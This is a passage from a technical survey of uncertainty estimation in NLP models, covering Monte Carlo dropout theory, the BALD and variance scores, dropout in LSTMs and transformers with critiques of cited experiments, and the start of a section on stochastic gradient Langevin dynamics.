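q(w_k) = p · N(μ_k, σ²I) + (1 − p) · N(0, σ²I)

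where N is a Gaussian distribution and σ is fixed at a tiny value. A draw of w_k is in practice either μ_k or zero, and zeroing the weights that leave a unit has the same effect as dropping the unit. One draw from q is therefore one dropout mask, and the μ_k are the weights that the trained network stores.

The integral in the first term is still too hard to compute, so they estimate it with one draw of the weights for each training text. For a classifier this gives the ordinary cross-entropy under a fresh mask. The KL term becomes, approximately, a penalty on squared weights. With N training texts, and leaving out a similar penalty on the biases, the objective is

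(1/N) Σ_n −ln p(y_n | x_n, θ̂_n) + (p l² / 2N) Σ_k ‖μ_k‖²

Here θ̂_n is the draw for text n, and l sets the width of the prior, which gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1/l². Training a classifier with dropout and a weight decay of λ = p l²/2N already minimises this objective.

Weight decay thus expresses the prior. With 10,000 training texts, p = 0.9 and l = 1, λ should be 0.000045, and with ten times as many texts it should be a tenth of that. Turning weight decay off is equivalent to using an infinitely wide prior. When the output is a number, such as a star rating, λ also determines the noise variance 1/τ that one adds to the variance of the passes, where τ = p l²/(2Nλ). With the same N, p and l but a λ of 0.00001, τ is 4.5 and the added variance is 0.22.

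The dropout rate controls the spread of q. If μ is 2 and p is 0.9, the weight is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.6. This standard deviation does not depend on the number of training texts, whereas a true posterior usually narrows with more data. Gal and Ghahramani fix p in advance, so q can narrow only if a new rate is chosen or the weights themselves change.

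Gal and Ghahramani's theorem formally concerns the deep Gaussian process, a layered model built from probability distributions over functions. The equivalence requires dropout before every weight layer. Their approximation of the KL term also requires many hidden units and a tiny σ, which must stay fixed because the KL term becomes infinite as σ goes to zero.

Even when all of this holds, training finds at best the closest member of the chosen family, which may not be close to the posterior. In the dialect example, no training review uses the second feature, so the exact posterior for its weight is as wide as the prior. But the penalty pushes μ for that weight to zero, so every mask gives a weight of zero and the passes show no uncertainty about it.

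### Three scores from the passes

Write p_m(c) for the probability of class c in pass m, p̄(c) for its average over the M passes, C for the number of classes and H for entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues use three scores:

Averaged maximum probability: 1 − max_c p̄(c)

Probability variance: (1/C) Σ_c (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(c) − p̄(c))²

BALD: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Active learning means choosing which texts to have labelled next, and a text on which plausible weight settings disagree is a good candidate. Some implementations, such as the one in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), divide by M − 1 when computing the variance. This does not change the ranking of texts if M is the same for all.

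Suppose we run a two-label classifier on two reviews, with four passes for each. The probability of "positive" is 0.5 in every pass for review A, and 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 for review B.

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "positive" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaged maximum probability score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability variance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
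| Average entropy of the passes | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| BALD | 0 | 0.49 |

In review A, every thinned network gives an uncertain prediction because the text is ambiguous, as with the one-word review "good", so all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. In review B, each thinned network gives a nearly certain prediction, but half of them must be wrong, so most of the uncertainty is model uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty, and BALD is that total minus the data uncertainty.

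Vazhentsev and colleagues write that BALD can be seen as "a measure of total uncertainty" and that the other two scores capture only model uncertainty. The formulas contradict both statements. BALD is 0 for review A, even though the review's label is as uncertain as it could be. The averaged maximum probability score takes its highest possible value for the same review, although the passes agree completely.

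BALD can therefore miss likely errors. The classifier is expected to misclassify half of all reviews like A, but BALD gives them its lowest scores. This matters in practice if data uncertainty dominates, as Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) suspected in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* after examining individual sequences.

Probability variance and BALD are both zero when all passes agree, but BALD increases more for the same difference between passes when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two passes that give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as two that give 0.01 and 0.11, but BALD is about 0.005 for the first pair and 0.026 for the second.

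BALD also comes out too low with too few passes. With one pass it is always 0. If each pass on review B gives 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chance, two passes agree half the time and give a BALD of 0, so the average over repeated two-pass trials is only 0.25.

### Why an LSTM needs a different mask

An LSTM reuses the same weights at every word. Its internal memory, the cell state c_t, changes according to

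c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ g_t

where ∘ multiplies element by element and g_t is a proposed update. The forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t have values between 0 and 1, which set how much old memory stays and how much of the update enters. An output gate o_t then gives the hidden state h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t). The network computes all three gates and the update from the current word vector x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1}.

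If dropout on the cell state uses p = 0.5 and a fresh mask at each word, a memory element that records "good" in "The food was good but we waited an hour" has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving the five masks up to "hour". If the whole review shares one mask, the element is either dropped at every word or kept at every word, so its chance of surviving is 1 in 2 regardless of the review's length.

*Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) avoided the problem by applying dropout only to connections between layers, not to those between time steps. In a network with L layers, information then passes through dropout L + 1 times, no matter how many words it crosses. But the recurrent weights are the same in every forward pass, so MC dropout with this network would capture no uncertainty about them.

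Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply dropout to the recurrent connections as well and keep the masks fixed within a sequence. They draw a mask z_x for the inputs and a mask z_h for the hidden state, and compute the gates and the update from x_t ∘ z_x and h_{t−1} ∘ z_h at every step. They also apply a fixed mask to the outputs, and they draw new masks for each sequence.

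The variational argument requires the same dropout mask at every word. A draw from the variational distribution q sets all the network's weights at once, and an LSTM uses the same weight matrix for every word. A fresh mask at each word would mean a different matrix for each word, which is not a draw from any distribution over the network's weights. The older view of dropout as an average over many thinned networks doesn't determine whether the mask should stay the same from word to word. *BayesFormer* (Sankararaman, Wang and Fang, 2022) later extended the derivation to transformers.

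The same reasoning applies to the table of word vectors, which often holds more parameters than any other layer. Each row belongs to a word type, so dropping a row removes every occurrence of that word from the text. In Gal and Ghahramani's example, "the dog and the cat" may lose both instances of "the", or it may lose "dog", but never just one "the". To save computation, the program can draw a mask only for the words that occur in the sequence.

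The shared mask's effect on memory depends on where the dropout acts. Semeniuta, Severyn and Barth (2016), in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss*, trained LSTMs to report the order of two marked symbols in a string of length 15 or 30, a task with four possible answers. They compared Gal and Ghahramani's scheme with one that Taesup Moon and others proposed in 2015 for speech recognition, which drops elements of the cell state. With fresh masks at each step, Moon's scheme needed 10 to 20 times as many iterations on the short strings and stayed at chance accuracy, 25%, on the long ones.

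With one mask per string, Moon's scheme reached 100% in training but fell to 25% or less on test strings, because ordinary test-time scaling shrinks the memory by a factor of p at every step. MC dropout should avoid this failure because it uses masks at test time instead of scaling. Gal and Ghahramani's scheme scored 100% at both lengths with either kind of mask. It masks only the copy of h_{t−1} that feeds the gates and the update, so the cell state can carry information without passing through dropout. The memory argument against fresh masks is therefore strong for dropout on the cell state, but much weaker for the connections that Gal and Ghahramani mask.

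### Results on language modelling and film reviews

Gal and Ghahramani tested their LSTMs on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of just under a million words of training text. The task is to predict each next word. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so a model that spread its probability evenly over 80 words each time would have a perplexity of 80. They used two sizes of network, with 650 and 1,500 units in each of two layers, and obtained these test perplexities:

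| Training and prediction | Medium LSTM | Large LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, training stopped early | 121.7 | 127.4 |
| Zaremba and colleagues' dropout, one pass | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Shared masks, one ordinary pass | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Shared masks, average of 1,000 passes | 78.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the new scheme accounts for 3.2 points of the improvement from 78.4 to 73.4, and averaging the passes accounts for the other 1.8. In these rows, each gate has its own masks. A version in which all the gates share masks trained faster, and averaging improved its large network from 75.0 to 74.1.

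The shared masks may not account for all of the 3.2-point improvement. Gal and Ghahramani also tuned weight decay, which Zaremba and colleagues had set to zero, and added dropout to the word vectors. When Semeniuta and colleagues applied the recurrent scheme to a smaller LSTM with no other dropout, a rate of 0.5 gave a perplexity of 112.5 with fresh masks and 117.9 with shared ones. At a rate of 0.25, the two perplexities were nearly equal.

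For comparison, Zaremba and colleagues reached 73.6 by averaging two separately trained large networks, and 69.5 with ten. Gal and Ghahramani combined the approaches by averaging ten of their own networks, each with MC dropout, and got 68.7. Zaremba and colleagues had needed 38 networks to reach that figure. All these numbers describe the averaged prediction. Gal and Ghahramani left the study of model uncertainty in these LSTMs for future work, including the question of whether disagreement between passes points to errors.

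Their other task was to predict the score of a film review from a 200-word segment, using a collection of 5,000 reviews and ten passes per prediction. Of the three LSTMs, only the one with shared masks did not overfit, and it had the lowest test error at the end of training. A related recurrent network without dropout reached a lower error after its second epoch, so stopping early would have given a better result. Stronger weight decay reduced the test error, which fits its role as the prior. Dropout on the recurrent connections led to overfitting unless the word vectors had dropout too. One ordinary pass gave about the same test error as the average over masks, so on this task the extra passes could be useful only for estimating uncertainty.

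### Adding a learned estimate of data uncertainty

Xiao and Wang combined MC dropout with a network that also learns how noisy each label is. For a numerical rating y, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

½ ((y − μ)/σ)² + ½ ln σ²

If the prediction is two stars off, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers this loss from 2.00 to 1.19. If it is only 0.2 stars off, the same change raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.70. A large σ therefore lowers the loss only on reviews where the network's errors tend to be large. At test time, each dropout pass gives a μ and a σ² for the split by the law of total variance. For classification, each logit has its own mean and variance, and training averages the softmax over random draws of the logits.

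They tested each part alone and both together on three tasks. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every short run of words, predicted ratings on Yelp and on the film site IMDB. An LSTM that reads in both directions marked names in news text, and Zaremba and colleagues' medium LSTM modelled the Penn Treebank. Both LSTMs used the same dropout mask throughout each sequence but had no dropout between time steps.

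| Version | Yelp 2013, squared error | IMDB, squared error | Names, F1 | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.71 | 3.62 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| With MC dropout | 0.57 | 3.20 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| With data uncertainty | 0.84 | 3.74 | 79.6 | 80.5 |
| With both | 0.57 | 3.13 | 78.5 | 79.2 |

(F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names found, so higher is better. In the other columns lower is better.)

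Nearly all the gain on ratings came from MC dropout. The data-uncertainty term alone made predictions worse, by 18% on Yelp 2013, which Xiao and Wang call a marginal loss. The size of the MC dropout gain is surprising because averaging hardly changed Gal and Ghahramani's test error on film reviews. A likely reason is the type of network. Gal and Ghahramani mention that ordinary test-time scaling works well elsewhere but is a poor substitute for averaging in convolutional layers, so the baseline may have been unusually weak. When Xiao and Wang treated the ratings as classes instead of numbers, the improvements were marginal.

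For names the pattern was reversed. The data-uncertainty term raised F1 by 2.1 points, and MC dropout lowered it by about 1 point with or without that term. Xiao and Wang suggest that averaging over passes caused the drop. The tagger picks the most probable tag for each word from the averaged probabilities, so the resulting sequence of tags may be one that no single pass would have produced. A single inconsistent tag in a name makes the whole name count as wrong.

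The Penn Treebank was the only dataset on which each part helped alone and the combination helped most. MC dropout accounted for 1.4 points of the improvement. The overall improvement was smaller than in Gal and Ghahramani's experiment, which Xiao and Wang attribute to the lack of dropout between time steps.

Their analysis of the estimates themselves deals mainly with data uncertainty. The Yelp reviews with the highest estimates were either very short or long accounts of what happened with few words of opinion, such as a customer's story of buying tyres. Those with the lowest were of medium length and full of strong praise or criticism.

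## Monte Carlo dropout in transformers

A transformer has many more places to apply dropout than an LSTM, and which ones are used affects both computing time and the quality of the uncertainty scores.

### Where the dropout layers are

Each layer of an encoder such as BERT has an attention block and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately. The layer adds each block's output to that block's input. The standard design has dropout in five kinds of places:

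- On the embeddings, it zeroes random elements of each token's vector before the first layer.
- On the attention weights, it cuts random links between words. In some passes "good" receives nothing from "hour".
- On the output of the attention block, it zeroes random elements before the addition.
- On the output of the feed-forward block, it does the same.
- In the classification head, it zeroes random elements of the vector that enters the last linear layer.

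Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, count 37 dropout layers in the body of ELECTRA-base, a successor to BERT, with three in each of its twelve layers and one in the embeddings. Residual connections add each block's input, unchanged, to its output, which softens the effect of dropout on that output. Similarly, Gal and Ghahramani did not apply their masks directly to the LSTM's cell state, so it could carry information past dropout.

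A dropout mask affects only the computations after it, so repeated passes can reuse the output of the layers before the first mask. In a twelve-layer model with dropout only in the last three layers, twenty passes require running the first nine layers once and the last three twenty times, or 69 layer computations. With dropout on the embeddings, all twelve layers must run twenty times, for a total of 240 layer computations. Dropout only in the classification head adds very little computation, since the program runs the body once and repeats only the last linear layer and the softmax.

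The variational argument for MC dropout does not cover these standard dropout placements. It applies only to masks that remove whole rows of a weight matrix, and dropping the attention weight between two tokens does not remove a row from any weight matrix. Standard software also samples a separate mask for each token position, although the transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the objection to sampling a new mask at each LSTM time step applies here too.

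Sankararaman and colleagues changed where dropout is applied to fit the derivation. Their model, BayesFormer, applies separate dropout masks to the vectors that form the queries, keys and values, masks the inputs to the embedding tables, and uses no dropout on the attention weights. They pre-trained it and an ordinary RoBERTa on the same 16 gigabytes of text. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, BayesFormer scored 63.3 and RoBERTa 62.1. Anyone who starts from an existing BERT or ELECTRA has to use the standard dropout positions, and only experiments then support the use of MC dropout.

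Two recent papers on larger models report different results on how much the position of dropout matters. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used dropout to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model artificially uncertain, then trained small classifiers to detect this uncertainty. Dropout in the attention layers gave better classifiers than dropout in the feed-forward layers, especially for detecting uncertainty before the model had answered. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether models could identify which sentence they had processed with dropout, and found no significant difference when the dropout was moved. Neither result is about the spread of repeated predictions.

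### Error detection with ELECTRA and DistilBERT

Shelmanov and colleagues tested whether that spread helps to find a classifier's mistakes. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, and DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model trained to imitate BERT, on three GLUE tasks: SST-2, MRPC and CoLA. The SST-2 task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the MRPC task is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers used only 2% of the SST-2 training data to imitate a task with few labels.

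For each task, they trained three copies of the model and ran the dropout predictions with five random seeds per copy. Each prediction used twenty passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. The first row of the table gives the ROC AUC, in percent, for detecting ELECTRA's errors with ordinary softmax confidence. The other rows give the change from that value.

| Dropout at test time | Score | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
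|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax confidence | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| All layers | Averaged maximum probability | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All layers | Probability variance | +4.7 | +7.2 | +2.9 |
| All layers | BALD | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Last layer | Averaged maximum probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last layer | Probability variance | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| Last layer | BALD | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |

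With every dropout layer on, all three scores beat softmax confidence on all three tasks. A good part of the gain comes from averaging the passes, since the averaged maximum probability beats softmax confidence without directly using the disagreement between them. Using disagreement adds about two more points on SST-2 and MRPC but nothing on CoLA. Perhaps more of the errors on CoLA come from sentences whose grammaticality is debatable, a kind of uncertainty that BALD is designed to exclude.

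DistilBERT gained less than ELECTRA-base. BALD with dropout active in all layers raised its ROC AUC by 2.3 points on SST-2 (from 76.6), 2.4 on MRPC (from 76.6) and 1.1 on CoLA (from 73.0). DistilBERT has half as many layers, so dropout masks are applied in fewer places, but the two models also differ in their pre-training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

The gains require much more computing time. On a single graphics card, ELECTRA took 3.07 seconds to classify the SST-2 development set once and 65.5 seconds with twenty passes through all layers. On MRPC, the time rose from 1.43 to 30.2 seconds. With only the last dropout layer on, the times were 3.17 seconds on SST-2 and 1.51 seconds on MRPC, but the scores were worse than those of the baseline that needs no extra passes.

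### Why random masks in the last layer fail

Shelmanov and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the arithmetic of the last layer suggests a reason. With two labels, the difference between the logits is d = Σ_i w_i h_i, where the h_i are the elements of the vector entering the last layer and the w_i are differences between the weights for the two labels. Modern software divides the elements it keeps by p, the probability of keeping them, so the mean of d stays the same under dropout. Its variance is

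Var(d) = ((1 − p) / p) Σ_i w_i² h_i²

When dropout is applied only in the last layer, the transformer body turns the text into fixed numbers h_i. The variance across dropout masks then depends only on the size of the products w_i h_i, where w_i are the last layer's weights. These products tend to be large when the classifier is confident, so a confident prediction can vary more than a doubtful one.

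Suppose two passes give logit differences of 0.9 and −0.1 for one text, and of 3.2 and 1.2 for another:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the two passes | 0.71, 0.48 | 0.96, 0.77 |
| Average probability | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Probability variance | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| BALD | 0.029 | 0.043 |

The first text is clearly more doubtful. The averaged probability and the variance both rank it as more uncertain, but BALD, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1, ranks the second text as more uncertain. This fits the results, where BALD lost the most and the averaged maximum probability lost almost nothing. Twenty passes also give only a rough estimate of a variance, which adds further error to the ranking.

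Dropout masks in the transformer body act before the network has finished processing the text. Removing a feature in an early layer may alter how later layers process a sentence, so the size of the resulting change can depend on how robustly the network represents that sentence.

### Choosing masks that differ from one another

Better dropout masks might make the last layer more useful for estimating uncertainty. Neurons in a trained network often duplicate one another. If ten neurons all respond to praise and a mask removes one, the other nine still pass on the signal, and the prediction hardly changes. *Dropout Strikes Back* (Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov, 2020) proposed drawing masks that avoid keeping many neurons of the same kind.

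Their method first runs a sample of data through the network and computes the correlation between the outputs of every pair of neurons in a layer. This gives a matrix C with ones on the diagonal. A determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution that favours varied subsets, then selects the set S of neurons to keep:

P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I)

Here C_S contains only the rows and columns of C that belong to S, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant of C_S is 1 if the neurons in S are uncorrelated and approaches 0 if any of them nearly duplicates another.

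In a layer of two neurons with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ² for keeping both neurons, 1 for keeping either one alone and, by convention, 1 for keeping neither, so the denominator is 4 − ρ². With ρ = 0, each of the four masks has a probability of 0.25, as in ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.5. With ρ = 0.95, the probability of keeping both neurons falls to 0.03, and each of the other masks has a probability of 0.32.

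Neurons now have different chances of selection, so the method divides each kept neuron's output by its chance of selection. This keeps the average input to the next layer unchanged. Drawing one mask takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, but the program can draw the masks once and reuse them for every text.

Tsymbalov and colleagues first tested DPP masks on small regression networks trained on tabular data. On one dataset about ship engines, ordinary MC dropout needed more than 100 passes before its estimates settled, while DPP masks worked well with ten.

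Shelmanov and colleagues used the method in the last dropout layer of their transformers. Single masks were unstable, so they combined several until enough neurons were active, at least 30% for ELECTRA on SST-2. These were the changes in ELECTRA's ROC AUC from softmax confidence:

| Score with DPP masks in the last layer | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged maximum probability | +3.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
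| Probability variance | +2.7 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| BALD | +0.7 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

Classifying the SST-2 development set took 3.33 seconds, only 8% longer than one ordinary run. Each mask keeps a varied set of features, so two passes can base their predictions on different evidence. Disagreement between them then suggests that the evidence conflicts. The much higher dropout rate alone doesn't explain the improvement, because raising the rate of ordinary MC dropout above 0.1 made both the classifier and error detection worse.

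The gains were limited to some tasks. Results on CoLA got worse with every score, and no gain for DistilBERT exceeded 0.6 points. The best score also differed between SST-2 and MRPC, so a user would need labelled errors to choose one. For ELECTRA, the researchers set a different rate for each task and describe no separate data for choosing it, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Masks in the last layer, however they are chosen, cannot recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

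Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, choose subnetworks inside the body instead. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The researchers remove different heads from copies of one trained transformer and merge the copies into a single network that gives all their predictions in one forward pass. They found that some heads were especially important for uncertainty, and that common ways of removing heads could harm calibration even when accuracy was maintained. Random masks do not account for these differences between heads.

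### Does dropout at test time make the classifier worse?

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, report that Monte Carlo dropout often causes many new errors, which can outweigh the benefit of better error detection. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from about 4 million to 355 million parameters, to judge items as true or false. Half the items tested what they call memory, by pairing a question from the SQuAD collection with its correct answer or with the answer to another question. The other half tested reasoning, by pairing a situation from HellaSWAG with a right or wrong continuation.

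With 100 passes at the usual rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. These five lost the most:

| Model | Dropout off | Dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, previously trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.497 |
| ALBERT | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| SpanBERT | 0.745 | 0.701 |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that MC dropout is unsuitable for models specialised in one task, but their scoring method does not support that conclusion. They computed the accuracy of each pass separately and then averaged the 100 accuracies, whereas MC dropout averages the probabilities first and outputs one label. If 60 of 100 passes give the right label for an item, their method scores the item as 0.6, but the averaged prediction will usually be right.

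The RoBERTa result shows how much this can matter. Its accuracy across passes had a mean of 0.497 and a standard deviation of 0.031. If each item has its own random masks, two different situations would fit these figures. In the first, half the items would get the right label in 73% of passes and the other half in 27%, so a majority vote would be right on 50% of items. In the second, 83% of the items would get the right label in 60% of passes and the rest in none, so a majority vote would be right on 83%, well above the 73.5% accuracy without dropout.

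The test set is also small, with only 200 items because the other 800 were used for training, and each model was trained only once. An accuracy of 0.735 on 200 items has a margin of error of about six points, and SpanBERT's loss amounts to nine items. Ten of the 19 models lost accuracy, which is close to what chance would produce. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.4 points. The five models in the table lost far more, so the other 14 must have gained about two points on average. ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes even with dropout supposedly off, which suggests that at least one of its dropout layers stayed on.

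Dropout appeared to harm memory more than reasoning. When Caiado and Hahsler raised the dropout rate to 0.6 throughout, average accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.533 on the memory items, but only from 0.508 to 0.497 on the reasoning items. They suggest that reasoning relies on more redundant connections. But guessing gives 0.5 on these items, so most of the models could not do the reasoning task even before the increase, and their accuracy could hardly fall. The memory items may not test memory very well either. Their wrong answers are taken from other questions and are often of the wrong type, such as a name where the question asks for a date, so a model can reject them without knowing the fact.

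Other experiments found little or no harm at a rate of 0.1. In *To BAN or Not to BAN*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) combined many passes of BERT into each prediction when detecting hate speech. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.4% on English tweets, from 70.8% to 71.5% on Croatian news comments and from 66.4% to 68.4% on Slovene Facebook comments. All three gains are within the variation between test splits, so they are better evidence that accuracy didn't fall much than that it improved.

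Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021), in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, trained a small transformer on film reviews and reported the mean accuracy of ten separate runs, much as Caiado and Hahsler did. Accuracy on 25,000 test reviews was 87.0% both with dropout off and with a dropout rate of 0.1. For a version trained and tested at a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.1%. Single passes can be as accurate as the full network if the dropout rate is low, at least in a one-layer model trained at that rate from the start.

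Pei and colleagues propose making the attention itself random by adding noise to the attention scores and mixing each key from a small set of learned vectors. This method reached 67.1% accuracy on customer reviews, a kind of text absent from training, compared with 63.4% for MC dropout. It requires a new training run.

### Using dropout to rescale attention

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, change the attention of a finished classifier without retraining it. Ordinary MC dropout measures variation at the output. UAT-LITE measures how much each token's embedding varies under dropout and uses the result inside the network:

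1. In each pass, apply dropout to the embeddings, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
2. For each token, compute the standard deviation of every element of its embedding over the passes so far, and average over the elements. Call this U_i for token i.
3. In the next pass, multiply the attention score between tokens i and j, before the softmax, by exp(−λU_i), where λ is a fixed positive constant.
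4. After M passes, average the logits and apply the softmax.

The aim is to reduce the influence of unstable tokens, but the default version above shrinks all the scores for token i by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the temperature of that token's attention. For example, if its scores for two words are 2 and −2, halving them changes the attention weights from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.88 and 0.12. An unstable token therefore spreads its attention more evenly, but other tokens can attend to it as much as before.

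It is also doubtful that U_i measures model uncertainty. At a dropout rate of 0.1, an embedding element of size z becomes z/0.9 in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of z/3. So apart from sampling noise, U_i is a third of the average size of the embedding's elements. The embedding depends on the token and its position but not on the other words, so the expected U_i for "bank" in fifth place is the same in a clear sentence as in an ambiguous one.

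Hossain and colleagues tested the method with BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI and SQuAD 2.0, where the task was to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. These were the ECE values, with M = 10 for both dropout methods:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncorrected | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| MC dropout | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
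| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| UAT-LITE and temperature scaling | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The paper's summary gives an average relative reduction in ECE of about 20% from uncorrected BERT, but the average before rounding fell from 0.1072 to 0.0964, a reduction of 10%. Averaging the three relative changes gives a reduction of about 6%, because ECE fell by 12% on SQuAD 2.0 and 22% on MNLI but rose by 15% on SST-2.

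Plain MC dropout with ten passes had a lower ECE than UAT-LITE on all three tasks. Hossain and colleagues credit the rescaled attention for UAT-LITE's improvement because MC dropout at UAT-LITE's higher dropout rates had an average ECE of 0.116, worse than uncorrected BERT. Rescaling may well repair some of the damage from those rates, but the results in the table are no reason to prefer it to plain MC dropout.

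Temperature scaling alone reduced the average ECE to about a third of its original value. Hossain and colleagues write that it had the lowest in-domain ECE, but in their table it has the second-lowest average. The lowest, 0.010, belongs to SNGP, a method that changes the network's last layer so that confidence falls with distance from the training data. SNGP's ECE of 0.001 on SQuAD 2.0 is suspiciously low, because with several thousand questions spread over several confidence bins, chance alone would normally produce a larger ECE even in a perfectly calibrated model. SNGP may have given nearly every question the same confidence, which would make its confidence scores useless for finding errors.

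MC dropout probably lowers ECE because averaging passes that disagree pulls the probabilities away from 0 and 1. It does not fit the size of this shift to labelled data, as temperature scaling does. The benefit also varies between experiments. In a text-classification test with BERT, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, found that MC dropout improved only the detection of text unlike the training data.

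The dropout methods also did not clearly improve the ranking of answers in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The area under the risk-coverage curve on MNLI, where lower is better, was 0.145 for uncorrected BERT and 0.148 for both MC dropout and UAT-LITE. On SQuAD 2.0 it was 0.319 for BERT, 0.315 for MC dropout and 0.318 for UAT-LITE. Shelmanov and colleagues did find gains for ELECTRA, but the two studies may differ because they used different uncertainty scores. Hossain and colleagues ranked answers only by the largest probability after averaging, while ELECTRA's biggest gains on SST-2 and MRPC came from BALD.

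On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, BERT took 62.9 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts. UAT-LITE, which used ten passes, took 1,427 milliseconds, almost 23 times as long. Temperature scaling added less than one millisecond. Hossain and colleagues recommend their method only for work without time pressure, or for the few inputs on which an ordinary pass already gives low confidence. Using it only on those inputs would miss the errors that BERT makes with high confidence.

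## Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for recurrent models

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to every training step, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit the training data about equally well. Copies of the weights saved along the way serve as samples from the posterior. SGLD is not limited to varying the weights by setting some of them to zero, as Monte Carlo dropout is.

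### From gradient descent to sampling

The method starts from the negative log posterior:

U(θ) = −ln p(θ) − Σ_n ln p(y_n | x_n, θ)

The second term is the total cross-entropy on the N training texts. With a Gaussian prior, the first term is ordinary weight decay. The posterior is proportional to exp(−U(θ)), so gradient descent on U leads towards the most probable weights and stays near them. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, add Gaussian noise to each step:

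θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇U(θ_t) + √(2η) ξ_t

Here η is the step size and ξ_t is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the noise in each weight has variance 2η. (Welling and Teh write ε for 2η, which gives a gradient factor of ε/2 and a noise variance of ε.)

To see where the factor of 2 comes from, imagine a huge number of copies of the same training run with a single weight, and let ρ(θ) be the density of copies at each value. The gradient steps carry copies downhill, which produces a flow of −ρU′. The noise moves copies from crowded values to sparse ones, and with variance 2η this flow is −ρ′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

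−ρU′ − ρ′ = 0

The solution is ρ ∝ exp(−U), which is the posterior. If the noise variance were 2ηT instead, the second flow would be −Tρ′ and the solution would be exp(−U/T), up to a constant. Halving the noise variance (T = 1/2) would give samples from the square of the posterior, rescaled to a total of 1, which is narrower and understates the uncertainty. Sampling from the posterior therefore requires a noise variance of 2η, whereas the user chooses the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout.

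This argument treats the steps as infinitely small. The effect of a finite step is easy to calculate if the posterior for a single weight is a standard Gaussian. Then U = θ²/2, the gradient is θ, and the update becomes

θ_{t+1} = (1 − η) θ_t + √(2η) ξ_t

The long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − η)²v + 2η, so v = 2/(2 − η). A step size η of 0.1 gives a variance of 1.05 instead of the correct value of 1. Older samplers remove this error by testing whether to accept or reject each step, but the test needs the whole training set. Welling and Teh omit it because the fraction of rejected steps approaches zero as the step size shrinks.

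### Minibatches and decreasing steps

Computing ∇U exactly would also take a full pass through the training data at every step. SGLD instead computes the gradient on a random minibatch of n texts and multiplies the likelihood part by N/n. The result is right on average, but it has some variance V, and the step adds η²V to the variance of the weight. In the Gaussian example the long-run variance becomes

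v = (2 + ηV) / (2 − η)

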